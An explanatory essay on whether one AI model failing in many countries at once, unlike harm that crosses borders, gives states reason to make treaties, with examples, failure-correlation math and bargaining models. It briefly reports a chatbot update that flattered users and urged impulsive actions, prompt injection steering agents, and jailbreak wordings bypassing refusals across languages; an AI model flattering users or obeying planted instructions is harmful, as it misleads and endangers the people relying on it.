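# One AI model failing in many countries at once, compared with harm that crosses borders: which gives states reason to make treaties?

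## What is the difference between a harm that crosses a border and one that strikes many countries at once?

Harm from a single source can reach several countries in two ways. It can cross a border, as when wind carries a factory's smoke into the next country and people fall ill there, although nobody there owns the factory or buys what it makes. It can also strike many countries at once, as when a company sends out a faulty update to a chatbot it runs in fifty countries, and people in all fifty get bad advice from it the same day. In the second case, the harm doesn't spread from one country to another, because the people in each country are harmed through their own use of the product.

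The smoke is an example of *cross-border spillover*, which is harm to people in one country from something that happens in another, and which their own country cannot stop by changing its use of the product. The faulty update causes *common-mode harm*, which is harm to people in several countries at about the same time from one shared cause, such as a fault in an AI model they all use. The term comes from engineering, where a common-mode failure disables several supposedly independent parts at once because they share a weakness.

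The two kinds of harm can usually be told apart by asking whether use of the product in country A would still harm people in country B if B stopped using it. The factory would still harm them, because the wind would carry its pollution into B even if B boycotted everything the factory makes. But once B blocks the chatbot, the bad advice no longer reaches anyone there, however many people in A keep asking for it.

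Something close to the chatbot case happened in 2025. On 25 April OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, rolled out an update that made the chatbot much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company began to undo the update on 28 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that a single default personality could not suit them all. Nobody has a count of the people hurt in those few days, but the episode does show that one company's change reached users all over the world within days.

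### Models, providers, home states and host states

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called *weights*. They start out more or less random, and training adjusts them until they turn an input, such as a question, into a useful output. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey that over 100 experts helped to produce, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) distinguish the model from the system that people use. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and other software.

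The *provider* is the company that develops a model and offers it to users, directly or through other firms. People can depend on a provider without knowing it, since a bank's customer-service chatbot may well run on a model whose name customers never see. An *update* is a change to a model or system in use. Providers usually train the existing model a little further or alter the software around it, rather than starting again from nothing. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) counted five major updates to the version of GPT-4o inside ChatGPT between its launch and the beginning of May 2025.

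How much control a provider keeps over a model after release depends on where the model runs. A *hosted* model runs on computers that the provider controls, and users send it requests over the internet. The provider can change it for everybody or switch it off. An *open-weight* model has trained weights that the provider has published, so anyone can download and run a copy. As Bengio and colleagues explain, nobody can then recall every copy. Websites that distribute models can take a bad one down, which deters casual users, but a determined person can find a copy elsewhere. The provider also cannot make anybody install a corrected version.

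In the test, "country B stops using the product" is therefore a realistic policy for a hosted model but much harder to enforce for open weights. B can order a provider to cut off access. It can also outlaw a downloaded file, but people already have copies on their machines.

The *home state* is the country whose law chiefly governs the provider, usually where it is based. A *host state* is any country where people use the model and may be harmed by it. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) puts the weekly users of conversational AI at over a billion and attributes almost all leading general-purpose models to companies in the United States and China, so very few home states matter. Those two countries are also host states, since their own residents use the models. A government may tolerate factory smoke that mostly blows abroad,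 but a faulty chatbot update affects people in the provider's home state as well as users elsewhere.

### Four examples

Wrong medical advice is one of the clearest examples of common-mode harm from AI. If a chatbot misstates the safe dose of a common drug, the same weakness can produce the same error for patients in Brazil and Poland, though neither error causes the other. A country could protect its residents from the error by blocking the chatbot, but they would also lose any good advice it gives.

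There are many chances for such errors, since about one chatbot conversation in four reportedly concerns health or wellness, according to the United Nations panel. A provider's checks can also miss them. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well as the others on standard tests.

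The chatbot's bad advice is a common-mode failure, but it can also cause a spillover. If the chatbot tells someone with a contagious disease that there is no need to stay at home, that person may infect a traveller, who can carry the disease home even to a country that has banned the chatbot.

**A cyberattack launched abroad with AI help** is spillover, however many countries it hits. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) includes a real example among its test cases. A group with links to the Chinese state used Claude Code, a programming agent from the American company Anthropic, to speed up espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries, until Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaign. Like the faulty update, this case involved one AI product and many countries over roughly the same period, but a targeted country could not have kept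 the intruders out by banning Claude.

An attack on AI that the victims themselves use combines both kinds of harm. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and an AI agent that reads them carries them out as though its user had given them. The attacker may be in country A, but the attack harms country B only if agents used in B are vulnerable to it. Bengio and colleagues show developers' figures in which the success rate of such attacks fell between 2024 and 2025 but remained relatively high. The hostile act comes from abroad, but it succeeds because of a common-mode weakness, which B could remove by not using the agent.

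**A sexual image made in one country of a person living in another** is spillover too. The victim may never have used the tool, and a ban in the victim's country does not bind a user elsewhere. That country can pursue the maker, provided it can reach them. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, describes one such success in *Court orders $343,500 penalty for posting deepfakes of Australian women*, against a man who had posted fake images of well-known women. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reports that he made and posted 12 images of six women between late 2022 and October 2023. The court had ordered him to take all reasonable steps to get images removed, and the Federal Court of Australia's *Warrant for Arrest* directed police to bring him in on a charge of contempt. These measures work only if the police can eventually reach the person. If the maker stays in a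 country that has no such law, or no interest in enforcing it, the victim's government has to ask that country for help.

The same tool will usually have local users as well. If an image generator lacks a filter it should have, people in every country can use it against their own neighbours and classmates, as happened with the chatbot Grok. A national block would prevent at least some of that. One missing filter can therefore cause common-mode harm through a product's local users and spillover through its foreign ones.

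**A service outage** is hard to fit to the test. The provider's computers fail, and offices in fifty countries stop work in the same hour. The test classes this as common-mode harm, because nobody in B suffers as a result of people in A using the product. But B can't escape the harm by giving up the product during the outage, since the harm is losing access to it. The test only makes sense here if B changes its habits beforehand, by keeping a second supplier or a way of working without AI. An outage can also cause spillover harm. If it freezes a bank in A, firms in B that were waiting for payment lose money even if they have never used AI.

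An interruption may also be deliberate. In June 2026 the United States placed export controls on advanced Anthropic models. The OECD's *U.S. Export Controls on Anthropic's AI Model Disrupt South Korea's Cybersecurity Collaboration* (2026) records that this restricted access for foreign users, including South Korean companies and government bodies taking part in a joint cyber-defence project. The entry reports no actual damage, only damage that could plausibly follow. Although the decision was made in Washington and the loss fell in Seoul, under the test this case belongs with the outage rather than with spillover. The loss reached South Korea only through its own reliance on the model, and other foreign users lost access for the same reason.

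### Sorting by who can stop the harm

If an engineer in California releases a faulty update that harms a user in Nairobi, the harm does cross a border in a loose sense. But the test sorts harms by who can stop them, not where they began. The faulty update differs from smoke because Kenya can keep out a chatbot and can't keep out smoke. Whether international law gives that difference any weight is a separate question.

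Some harms start with a foreign actor and reach many countries through the same AI models, so it helps to apply the test to each step. Gomez and colleagues describe a network of more than 280 websites, with links to Russian military intelligence, that published disinformation so that AI developers would collect it as training data. In one audit, ten major chatbots repeated the network's stories 33% of the time. A country that gave up chatbots would no longer get the stories from them, but the websites would still be there. Faults can also pass from one model to the next. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), a paper on liability for AI, points out that spillovers grow when harmful outputs end up in later training data.

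 A country that drops one faulty model may therefore meet the same fault again in another model that learned from it.

Writers on global problems often confuse harm that crosses borders with harm that occurs in many countries at once, because the word "global" covers both. In *Rethinking the 'global' in global health*, Bozorgmehr (2010) found that some definitions of "global" in medicine meant "worldwide" and others meant "transcending national boundaries". Bozorgmehr objected that calling obesity a global health problem because it occurs worldwide adds nothing, since public health specialists already deal with food and exercise. A sceptic about AI treaties could likewise call bad chatbot advice in fifty countries fifty ordinary consumer-protection cases. The comparison is imperfect because the bad advice would have a single cause, a faulty hosted model that one company could repair, while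 obesity has no such cause.

Gomez and colleagues faced this problem in practice when they drew up criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. They asked separately whether incidents share a root cause and whether containing them takes coordination between countries. The two questions were harder to separate for slow psychological harm. OpenAI had estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, though the figure doesn't measure how many of them the chatbot had made worse. Because harm of this sort is always present everywhere, it permanently meets the cross-border criteria, which then can't help anyone decide when to respond. Under the test with countries A and B, most of it is common-mode harm that crosses no border.

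Coordination can still be useful. Gomez and Machado stress in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, a plainer account of the same work, that the information needed to spot a pattern is scattered among providers and other bodies. A health ministry with three odd cases may not know that forty other ministries have three each.

### Treaties, joint statements and acting alone

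Governments can respond to either kind of harm together under a *binding agreement*, together without one, or separately. A binding agreement is a treaty or similar instrument that creates legal duties between states. A joint statement records what governments think or intend, and a government that ignores it breaks no legal duty. The Bletchley Declaration, from the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, is a joint statement.

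Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describe a scale from "hard" to "soft" law, with treaties at the hard end and declarations, guidelines and codes of conduct at the soft end. *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals for new international bodies, notes that informal norms can carry some force even though they are vaguer and harder to enforce. It also notes that the United States has been moving from treaties towards non-binding agreements.

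*Separate national responses* are the blocks, fines, investigations or new laws that each state adopts on its own authority, even if many do so in the same week. They can have effects abroad. For example, a provider that changes its model to comply with the law in one large market may find it simpler to make the change everywhere, so people in other countries benefit too.

The familiar argument for a treaty starts from spillover. If smoke from country A drifts into country B, B cannot stop it, so B needs a promise from A and will offer something to get it. Tallberg and colleagues give such cross-border externalities (costs that fall on people in other countries) as one reason for global rules on AI. Their other reason is that AI companies operate in many jurisdictions at once. This is closer to the case of one chatbot failing in many countries, but it is more about regulators' reach than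 about a harm that states share. In *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024) use four factors that push states towards international rules: cross-border externalities, companies moving to wherever the rules are weakest, unequal capacity to govern, and incompatible national standards. Simultaneous harm is not one of the four, but their results may still bear on it. They find strong benefits from international work on monitoring incidents and evaluating models, but lower or mixed benefits from such work on reducing bias, even though a biased model can treat people unfairly in every country that uses it.

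Suffering the same harm together may give states a reason to bind one another. B can block the faulty chatbot immediately without a promise from A, but this is enough only if B knows about the fault, can manage without the product, and acts before the damage is done. Most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, according to the United Nations panel, and a block in B does not fix the fault for anyone else. A correction by the provider would protect users everywhere, whichever country had pressed for it, so each government might prefer to let another do the pressing.

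## How can one model fail in many countries at the same time?

A hospital that must not lose power might buy two emergency generators. If each fails to start one time in a hundred, and the failures are independent, both will fail only one time in ten thousand. But if both draw on the same tank, bad fuel will cause a common-mode failure, in which a single fault stops both from starting.

The *beta factor*, or β, is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it has in common with the others. Suppose β is 10% for the generators, and each generator fails ten times in a thousand attempts to start. Nine of those failures have causes of their own, and one comes from the fuel. The chance that both generators fail is then about 0.001 (the fuel) plus 0.009 × 0.009 (separate failures), or about one in 925. This fairly small shared cause makes a double failure about eleven times as likely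 as it would be if the generators failed independently. A third generator on the same tank would barely help, because the one-in-a-thousand chance of bad fuel would remain. According to Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, the beta factor has become the usual model for such calculations because IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, considers it.

With AI, the countries correspond to the generators and the model to the tank. A country's β would be the share of its serious AI harms that come from a cause also at work abroad. Calculating it would require incident records from many countries that list each incident's known cause, and such records are scattered.

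### Where the fault can sit

A deployed model has several layers, and a fault reaches users abroad by a different route from each.

The lowest layer is the training data. Companies train language models largely on the public internet, so their training data overlaps. If dozens of websites copy the same wrong dose for a drug, the mistake can get into models from several providers and reach patients wherever people use those models. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) gives the example of several hospitals that build their own dose calculators from similar public datasets and then all prescribe the wrong amount at once. Li, Sarna and Lin, who work for insurers, also trained very different types of model, from simple linear regression to neural networks, on one set of Californian house prices. The errors of every pair of models were positively correlated,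 and similar types had the most similar errors.

A shared fault can also lie in a model's weights. If a bank in Jakarta and a clinic in Lima run their software on the same model, the fault will turn up in both places. Many firms *fine-tune* a model, or train it a little further on their own data, but Li and colleagues warn that the customised versions are likely to inherit the original's defects. Because few companies make the leading models, one fault can affect many users. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring AI, says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold 80% of the market, and that a flaw at one of them could quickly spread to every application that uses its models. The paper adds that providers have partial protection because each runs several families of model, which don't all fail in the same way.

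After the main training, the provider trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. When this safety training is faulty, it is usually because it didn't cover some kind of request or some way of phrasing one. Every copy of the model's weights has the same gap, so once a user in one country finds a wording that gets past the refusals and posts it online, it will probably work for users of that model in every other country.

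The *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the provider, or a firm building on the model, places before each conversation. Changing it doesn't require retraining the model, so a faulty instruction can take effect worldwide within minutes. Some instructions are faulty only in certain countries. For example, an instruction to send anyone in distress to 988, the American crisis line, would be useless to someone in Poland. If a firm building on the model writes the faulty instruction, only that firm's customers are at risk.

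The company hosting a model can change its weights and system prompt for all users through a central update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. Users don't have to install anything and may not know about the change.

The top layer is hosting, meaning the computers that run the model. If hosting fails, people lose access to the model's answers, but the answers don't get worse. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) report that by May 2023, over 60% of the hundred largest American companies and eight of the ten largest federal agencies used algorithms from the hiring company HireVue. They point out that a long outage could disrupt hiring at thousands of employers.

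A provider's updates and outages don't affect someone who runs a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, but the copy keeps any faults in its original weights for as long as it exists.

### Why the damage is uneven

The same fault does more damage in some countries than in others, partly because of language. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, with 75 harmful requests. The model gave no unsafe answers in English. When the same requests were machine-translated into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, it gave 35 unsafe answers out of 375, or 9.3%. The rate ranged from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali, a difference of only three answers, so the ranking of the five languages means little. The gap between English and the other languages is harder to attribute to chance, but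 the results still call for caution because another AI model judged the answers. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) also finds weaker safeguards in languages with little training text, along with much more uncertain responses.

English isn't always the safer language, though. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) gave leading models 1,235 tasks, in English and Korean, meant to extract dangerous material about weapons, terrorism, crime and state secrets. The models generally produced less harmful material in Korean. When the researchers removed the elaborate tricks from the prompts and asked directly, Korean was still slightly safer in closed models but riskier than English in open ones. A government therefore can't judge the risk to its residents from a test in English or another language that isn't theirs. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations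 Across Global Languages* (2026) describes how government offices from nine jurisdictions, including Kenya, Japan and the European Union, have begun to test models together in ten languages.

The harm also depends on local safeguards. A wrong dose from a chatbot will do less harm where a pharmacist has to approve the purchase than where anyone can buy the drug off the shelf. People may also be using different versions of the model. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update, free users got the old version back while paying users were still waiting, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. A country where few people ask chatbots about their health will have few injuries from bad chatbot advice.

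### Fifty countries with a 2% risk

If each of 50 countries has a 2% chance of serious harm from AI in a given year, then on average one country a year will suffer it (50 × 0.02 = 1). The average is the same whether the harms are independent or all come from one model, because it depends only on each country's own chance of harm.

The spread around the average does depend on the connection. Let r be the correlation between any two countries' outcomes. It is 0 if harm in one country makes harm in another no likelier, and 1 if the two always suffer or escape together. Variance is the standard measure of spread. If p is each country's risk, each country contributes p(1 − p) to the variance, and each pair contributes 2rp(1 − p). Among n countries there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the total is:

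Var = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

With 50 countries and a 2% yearly risk in each, the variance is 0.98 when r is 0 and 49 when r is 1. Real cases will lie somewhere between. In the middle column below, β is 10%. This means that one shared fault, with a yearly chance of 0.2%, harms all 50 countries, and separate local causes make up the rest of each country's 2%. The correlation r is then also about 0.1.

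| | Independent (r = 0) | One-tenth shared (r ≈ 0.1) | Fully shared (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to each country | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Average number harmed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 0.98 | 5.7 | 49 |
| Chance that no country suffers | 36% | 40% | 98% |
| Chance that all 50 suffer | almost nil | 0.2% | 2% |

The columns differ only in the pattern across countries. Each country's own risk is the same, so a government that looked just at its own residents would see no difference.

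Whether other countries are in trouble at the same time can still matter to a country that needs help. With independent risks, five or more countries suffer in the same year only about once in 300 years, so another country can nearly always lend investigators or hospital beds. With a fully shared risk, no country is harmed in 49 years out of 50, but in the other year every country needs help at once. Insurers call this accumulation risk, and they worry about it because a company that could easily pay one claim a year may not survive fifty in a week.

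Philosophers and economists have had a similar argument about hiring. Suppose all firms rank job applicants with one algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that with a fixed number of jobs and candidates, the same number of people end up without work as when every firm has its own algorithm, though they are probably different people. The total amount of AI harm isn't fixed in this way, so the 2% in every column is an assumption, made to isolate the effect of sharing a model. One large provider might test its model better than fifty small ones could, which would lower the risk for everybody, but it would also be a more tempting target for attackers.

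### How often models fail together

Most of the evidence comes from research on *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Researchers usually start from a 2021 paper by Kleinberg and Raghavan. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), that paper showed that a scoring rule can look best to each user and still lower overall welfare when everyone adopts it. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) then proposed that systems with shared components would give the same people the same results. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a study that found commercial systems did fail the same people more often than expected.

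*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often more than 350 language models make the same mistakes. Two good models will agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer. One dataset held the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. Models that picked among the wrong options at random would agree a third of the time, but the average was 60%. In a second dataset, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had more options, the average was 42%, against 12.7% by chance, and every pair agreed more often than chance would predict.

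These comparisons set the level of agreement expected by chance too low, because they assume that all wrong answers are equally likely. A trick question leads nearly all models and people to the same wrong answer, so some of the agreement comes from the questions rather than from anything the models have in common. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to right than others and that their measure ignores this. The reason two chatbots recommended the same wrong dose makes no difference to a patient.

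Bommasani and colleagues studied real decisions using records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for 156 employers. The records run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, and an algorithm for each position used the results to decide whether to recommend them. Employers usually rejected applicants it did not recommend. The company reused an applicant's game results for any further application within 330 days, so several firms could reject somebody who had played badly once.

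Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none of them. The average application had a 41.8% chance of failing, so if the decisions were independent, only about one applicant in 6,000 would fail all ten. This comparison is rough because some positions were much harder to get than others, but the observed rate of total rejection was also well above the researchers' own baseline, which accounted for each position's rejection rate. The researchers also re-examined an earlier experiment in which other economists sent some 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American firms that did not all use the same screening company. In that experiment, total rejections were about as frequent as independent decisions would produce.

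To test whether the rejected applicants could have done better elsewhere, the researchers had pymetrics run 939 of them through 495 of its models. Each applicant would have received a recommendation from at least 52 models. But people apply for only some of the available jobs. When the simulation was limited to jobs that similar applicants had applied for, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. The study has no outside measure of how good the applicants were, so some of the repeated rejections may have been correct. Game-based screening may also differ from other methods.

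Even exact copies of one model do not always fail together, because a language model's output is partly random. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of copies that answered the same 50 forecasting questions. Ten such copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, by the same formula as for the fifty countries: 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4.

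However, 0.68 does not belong in the fifty-country example, because these studies measure correlation across models, copies or employers, not countries. The pymetrics data came from many countries, but the researchers did not compare rejections between them. Estimating r for countries would require counting the same harm in the same way in many of them, and differences in language, safeguards and habits of use would probably put r well below the figure for identical copies.

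### Why changing provider may not help

If country B blocks a faulty chatbot, most of its users there will switch to another. Whether that makes them safer depends on where the fault was. They can avoid a bad system prompt, a bad update or an outage by switching, because these faults are specific to one provider. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says that most firms building on AI models keep a second provider ready, so a failure at one company would not take down every application.

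Faults that come from common training data or similar training methods are harder to escape by switching models. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but also that the more accurate two models were, the more their mistakes coincided, even when they came from different companies. In the dataset with 71 models, accuracy had a larger effect than having the same maker. People who leave one leading model usually switch to another, so they move between the models whose mistakes overlap most. The oddest pair was a Google model and one from the company Writer, which gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly stated any direct relationship between them.

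Using models from different providers reduces shared rejection but can leave much of it in place. In a simulation by the same researchers, up to 20 firms ranked applicants for the same kind of job and each interviewed its top quarter. If all the firms used one model, three-quarters of the applicants would get no interview anywhere. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, the share was about 20%. With independent rankings, it would have been 0.3%. Some of the applicants rejected by every firm were presumably unsuitable for the job, so 0.3% is not the figure to aim for.

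Models from different companies also tend to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback and similar architecture as causes. The correlations probably overstate the shared fault, because when something unlikely happens, all sensible forecasters err in the same direction. Programming tests avoid this problem because a program either passes or fails. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues with twelve models and 224 programming problems, in which programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than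 half as much as combining five independent ones would have.

A fault can also be common to many providers and still do nearly all its damage in one country. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. On questions that some of them got wrong, the failing models chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but a lawyer who asked all 15 would have no way of telling which answer was correct. The paper concludes that improvement has to come from better individual models or from *grounding*, which means making a model work from reliable source documents, such as statutes.

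## Does being harmed together give states a reason to bind one another?

Economists usually justify treaties by the effects of one state's choices on another. Posner and Sykes, in *Economic Foundations of International Law*, assume that states use international law to deal with foreign actions that affect their own citizens, and to gain from cooperation. When smoke drifts from country A into country B, B can pay A to reduce it, and both may be better off. If A's choices don't affect B, B has no reason to pay A to change them.

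*Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, a commentary in the magazine *Resources*, applies this reasoning to the climate. Warming depends on the sum of all countries' emissions, so each country has an incentive to let the others make the cuts. The commentary notes that the incentive would be different if each country's climate depended only on its own emissions. Each country would then presumably cut its emissions as far as it thought worthwhile, and a treaty would add little.

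A faulty chatbot is like this imaginary climate because each country is harmed through its own use of the chatbot. But the comparison holds only for some failures, depending on what it takes to fix them.

### Ten states and four remedies

Take ten states and some invented numbers, which could be millions of dollars.

In the *spillover* case, a factory in one state pollutes all ten. The factory's state loses 5 and the other nine lose 10 each, or 95 in all. A filter would cost the factory's state 15, and it won't spend 15 to save 5. A treaty can solve this by having the other nine pay 2 each. The factory's state then collects 18, buys the filter, keeps 3 and no longer loses 5, so it is 8 better off. Each of the others is also 8 better off, having paid 2 to save 10.

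Now suppose that each of the ten states loses 10 from a faulty chatbot but would lose only 4 by blocking it, counting the good answers its residents would miss. With this *local remedy*, every state blocks the chatbot and gains 6, whatever the other nine do. A treaty requiring them all to block it would add nothing, and it could harm a state that relied on the chatbot so heavily that blocking it meant losing 12. That state would be better off tolerating the fault.

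Suppose next that no state can do without the chatbot. One investigation, costing 15, would force the provider to correct the model for everyone. No state will spend 15 alone to save 10. But if all ten split the cost of this *shared remedy*, each pays 1.5 and is 8.5 better off.

Finally, suppose the provider makes *separate repairs*, correcting only the version it sells in each state that forces it to. No state will act alone, and acting together doesn't help because the ten states would have to spend 150 to prevent harm worth 100.

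| | Total loss if nobody acts | Cost of the remedy | What states do alone | Total gain from an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spillover | 95 | 15, once | Nothing | 80 |
| Local remedy | 100 | 4 in each state | All ten block | 0 |
| Shared remedy | 100 | 15, once | Nothing | 85 |
| Separate repairs | 100 | 15 in each state | Nothing | 0 |

The chatbot does the same damage to the same states at the same time in each of the last three rows, but an agreement creates value in only one. States therefore have a reason to bind one another when they share a remedy, not merely when they share a harm.

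### Who pays for a shared remedy

The shared remedy is worth as much to the ten states as the factory's filter, but the bargaining is different. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, compares problems such as overfishing to the *prisoners' dilemma*, a game in which players who each pursue their own interest produce a result that is bad for all. Barrett contrasts this with a *coordination game*, in which each player wants to do what the others are doing. States can solve a coordination game without enforcement.

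Whether a state gains by helping to fund the investigation depends on what others contribute. If one state has put up 7.5 and nobody else will contribute, a second state gains by adding the other 7.5, because it saves 10. If others have already covered the full cost, it does better to pay nothing.

Suppose all ten states agree to pay 1.5 each and one pulls out. The other nine still gain by going ahead at about 1.7 each, so the state that left gets the repair for free. Others can leave too, until only two remain, paying 7.5 each. If either of those left, the investigation would stop. No outside body can effectively enforce agreements between countries, as Barrett stresses, so a treaty has to be one that its members want to keep. In this example, a treaty between two states would meet that condition, but one among all ten might not.

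A single state may even act alone. If one of the ten stood to lose 20, it would pay the 15 itself. The Resources commentary gives the extreme case of an asteroid on course for Earth, which would be worth deflecting even if one country had to do it by itself.

The provider may also act before any government does. OpenAI began to undo its GPT-4o update three days after releasing it, sooner than a regulator could have finished an investigation. Governments have to force a repair mainly when the provider disputes the fault or profits from it.

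Whether a repair reaches everyone depends largely on what it costs the provider to keep several versions of the product. Siegmann and Anderljung explain in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that separate versions are expensive when they differ in a basic feature that developers settle early, because the company then has to maintain two sets of technology. By that reasoning, a fault in a model's weights will probably get one repair for the whole world, but a provider can much more easily confine a new system prompt or image filter to one country.

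Many real cases probably fall in between, because states can share evidence even when each needs its own repair. Suppose that 12 of the 15 goes on finding and proving the fault, and the other 3 on making the provider correct the local version. If the ten states share the first cost, each pays 1.2 for evidence and 3 for enforcement, or 4.2 in total, to save 10.

### Reasons to cooperate when no harm crosses a border

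Dennis and colleagues applied their four factors to nine areas of policy on data, computing power and models. One factor, cross-border externalities, is absent from common-mode harm by definition, but the other three (lax jurisdictions, unequal capacity to govern and clashing standards) don't require the harm to cross borders.

They found strong benefits from international work in overseeing the firms that supply computing power, tracing where content came from, evaluating models, monitoring incidents and setting procedures for managing risk. The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, tracing training data, distributing chips and reducing bias. Some of this fits the ten-state example, since any country can use a good test of a model or a record of an incident, while what counts as privacy or unfair treatment depends more on local law. The finding on chips fits less well, because one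 country's exports affect what another can build.

Clashing standards are the easiest of these problems to settle without a treaty. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (2026) describes how one AI system can count as low risk in one country and high risk in another, so its provider must undergo duplicate assessments. The paper proposes a common technical format for describing risks, to be used alongside national laws. Adopting such a format is close to a coordination game, because once most countries use it, the rest save trouble by using it too. The paper also warns that standards can shut out small firms and firms from poorer countries unless they are open and cheap to follow.

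### Incident reports that help everyone

A country that reports an AI incident helps every other country where people use the same model, but it alone bears the trouble and embarrassment of reporting. Governments are therefore likely to report less than would be best for all of them.

The loss could be serious, since three bad injuries in each of forty countries add up to 120. SB 53, a Californian law on the most capable models, sets thresholds such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Gomez and colleagues point out that these thresholds apply to single incidents, and that the law has no rule for adding up related ones. They find a similar gap in the European Union's AI Act. By contrast, the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance, known as DORA, require firms to group incidents that have the same root cause, and they judge an incident's seriousness partly by whether it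 affects two or more member states.

The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) gives another reason to pool reports. Governments need evidence of what has gone wrong before they can agree on "red lines" (things AI must never do) and enforce them.

States harmed by the same AI failure don't necessarily need a treaty. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) expects distributed networks to remain the main means of coordinating AI policy, much as in finance and food safety, where no central authority controls the rules. A network should be enough for some of the work, such as agreeing on definitions. OpenAI counts users who show psychiatric risk factors, while Anthropic measures what it calls "disempowerment potential", and Gomez and colleagues explain that nobody can combine such figures without agreed definitions. Once those exist, few governments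 would have a reason to depart from them.

Networks are less effective when someone wants to keep the information private. Providers hold many of the records that investigators would need, and a home state may hesitate to make its own companies hand over evidence that foreign regulators could use against them. A legal duty to share information would be more useful in these cases. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes standard procedures for sharing information, investigating jointly and collecting evidence, based on the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a binding treaty. But cybercriminals often attack victims in other countries, so the states that made that treaty were dealing with harm that crossed borders. The convention is therefore a better guide to how joint investigations could work than to whether states would agree to them over a faulty chatbot.

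### Small markets and the Brussels effect

A small country may know what is wrong with a model and still be unable to get it fixed. Suppose the provider earns 3 a year there and fixing the model would cost 10. If the government insists, the provider will leave. But the provider earns 30 a year from ten such countries, so if they all make the same demand, it will pay the 10 to stay.

For the threat to work, the provider has to believe that all ten governments would give up the product, and each government will be tempted to let the others take that risk. If they bound themselves in advance, the threat would be more credible. They may also lose access to more than one chatbot. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, note that developers may be unwilling to export to countries whose rules are inconsistent or unsuitable. Even fairly large countries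 worry about access. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Agentic inequality*, the school's researchers have told British MPs that Britain cannot count on continued access to the most advanced systems.

The main objection is that small countries can rely on a large regulator without any treaty. The *Brussels effect* is the spread of EU rules to places where the EU has no authority. Siegmann and Anderljung distinguish two forms. In the *de facto* effect, a company sells its EU-compliant product elsewhere too, because a second version would cost more than it brought in. In the *de jure* effect, other governments copy the EU's law.

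The de facto effect occurs only if the EU market is too valuable to abandon and the EU's rules are stricter than other countries' and properly enforced. Customers must also not leave the compliant product for something cheaper, and making separate versions for different markets must be expensive. When all these conditions hold, the EU is like the state that stands to lose 20 in the ten-state example: it pays for the repair to protect its own residents, and everyone else benefits.

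Copying the law can also strengthen a small country's bargaining position. If the provider already sells a compliant version in Europe, supplying it to one more country costs little, so the provider has less reason to leave. Even after copying the law, the government still needs people who can tell whether the product complies.

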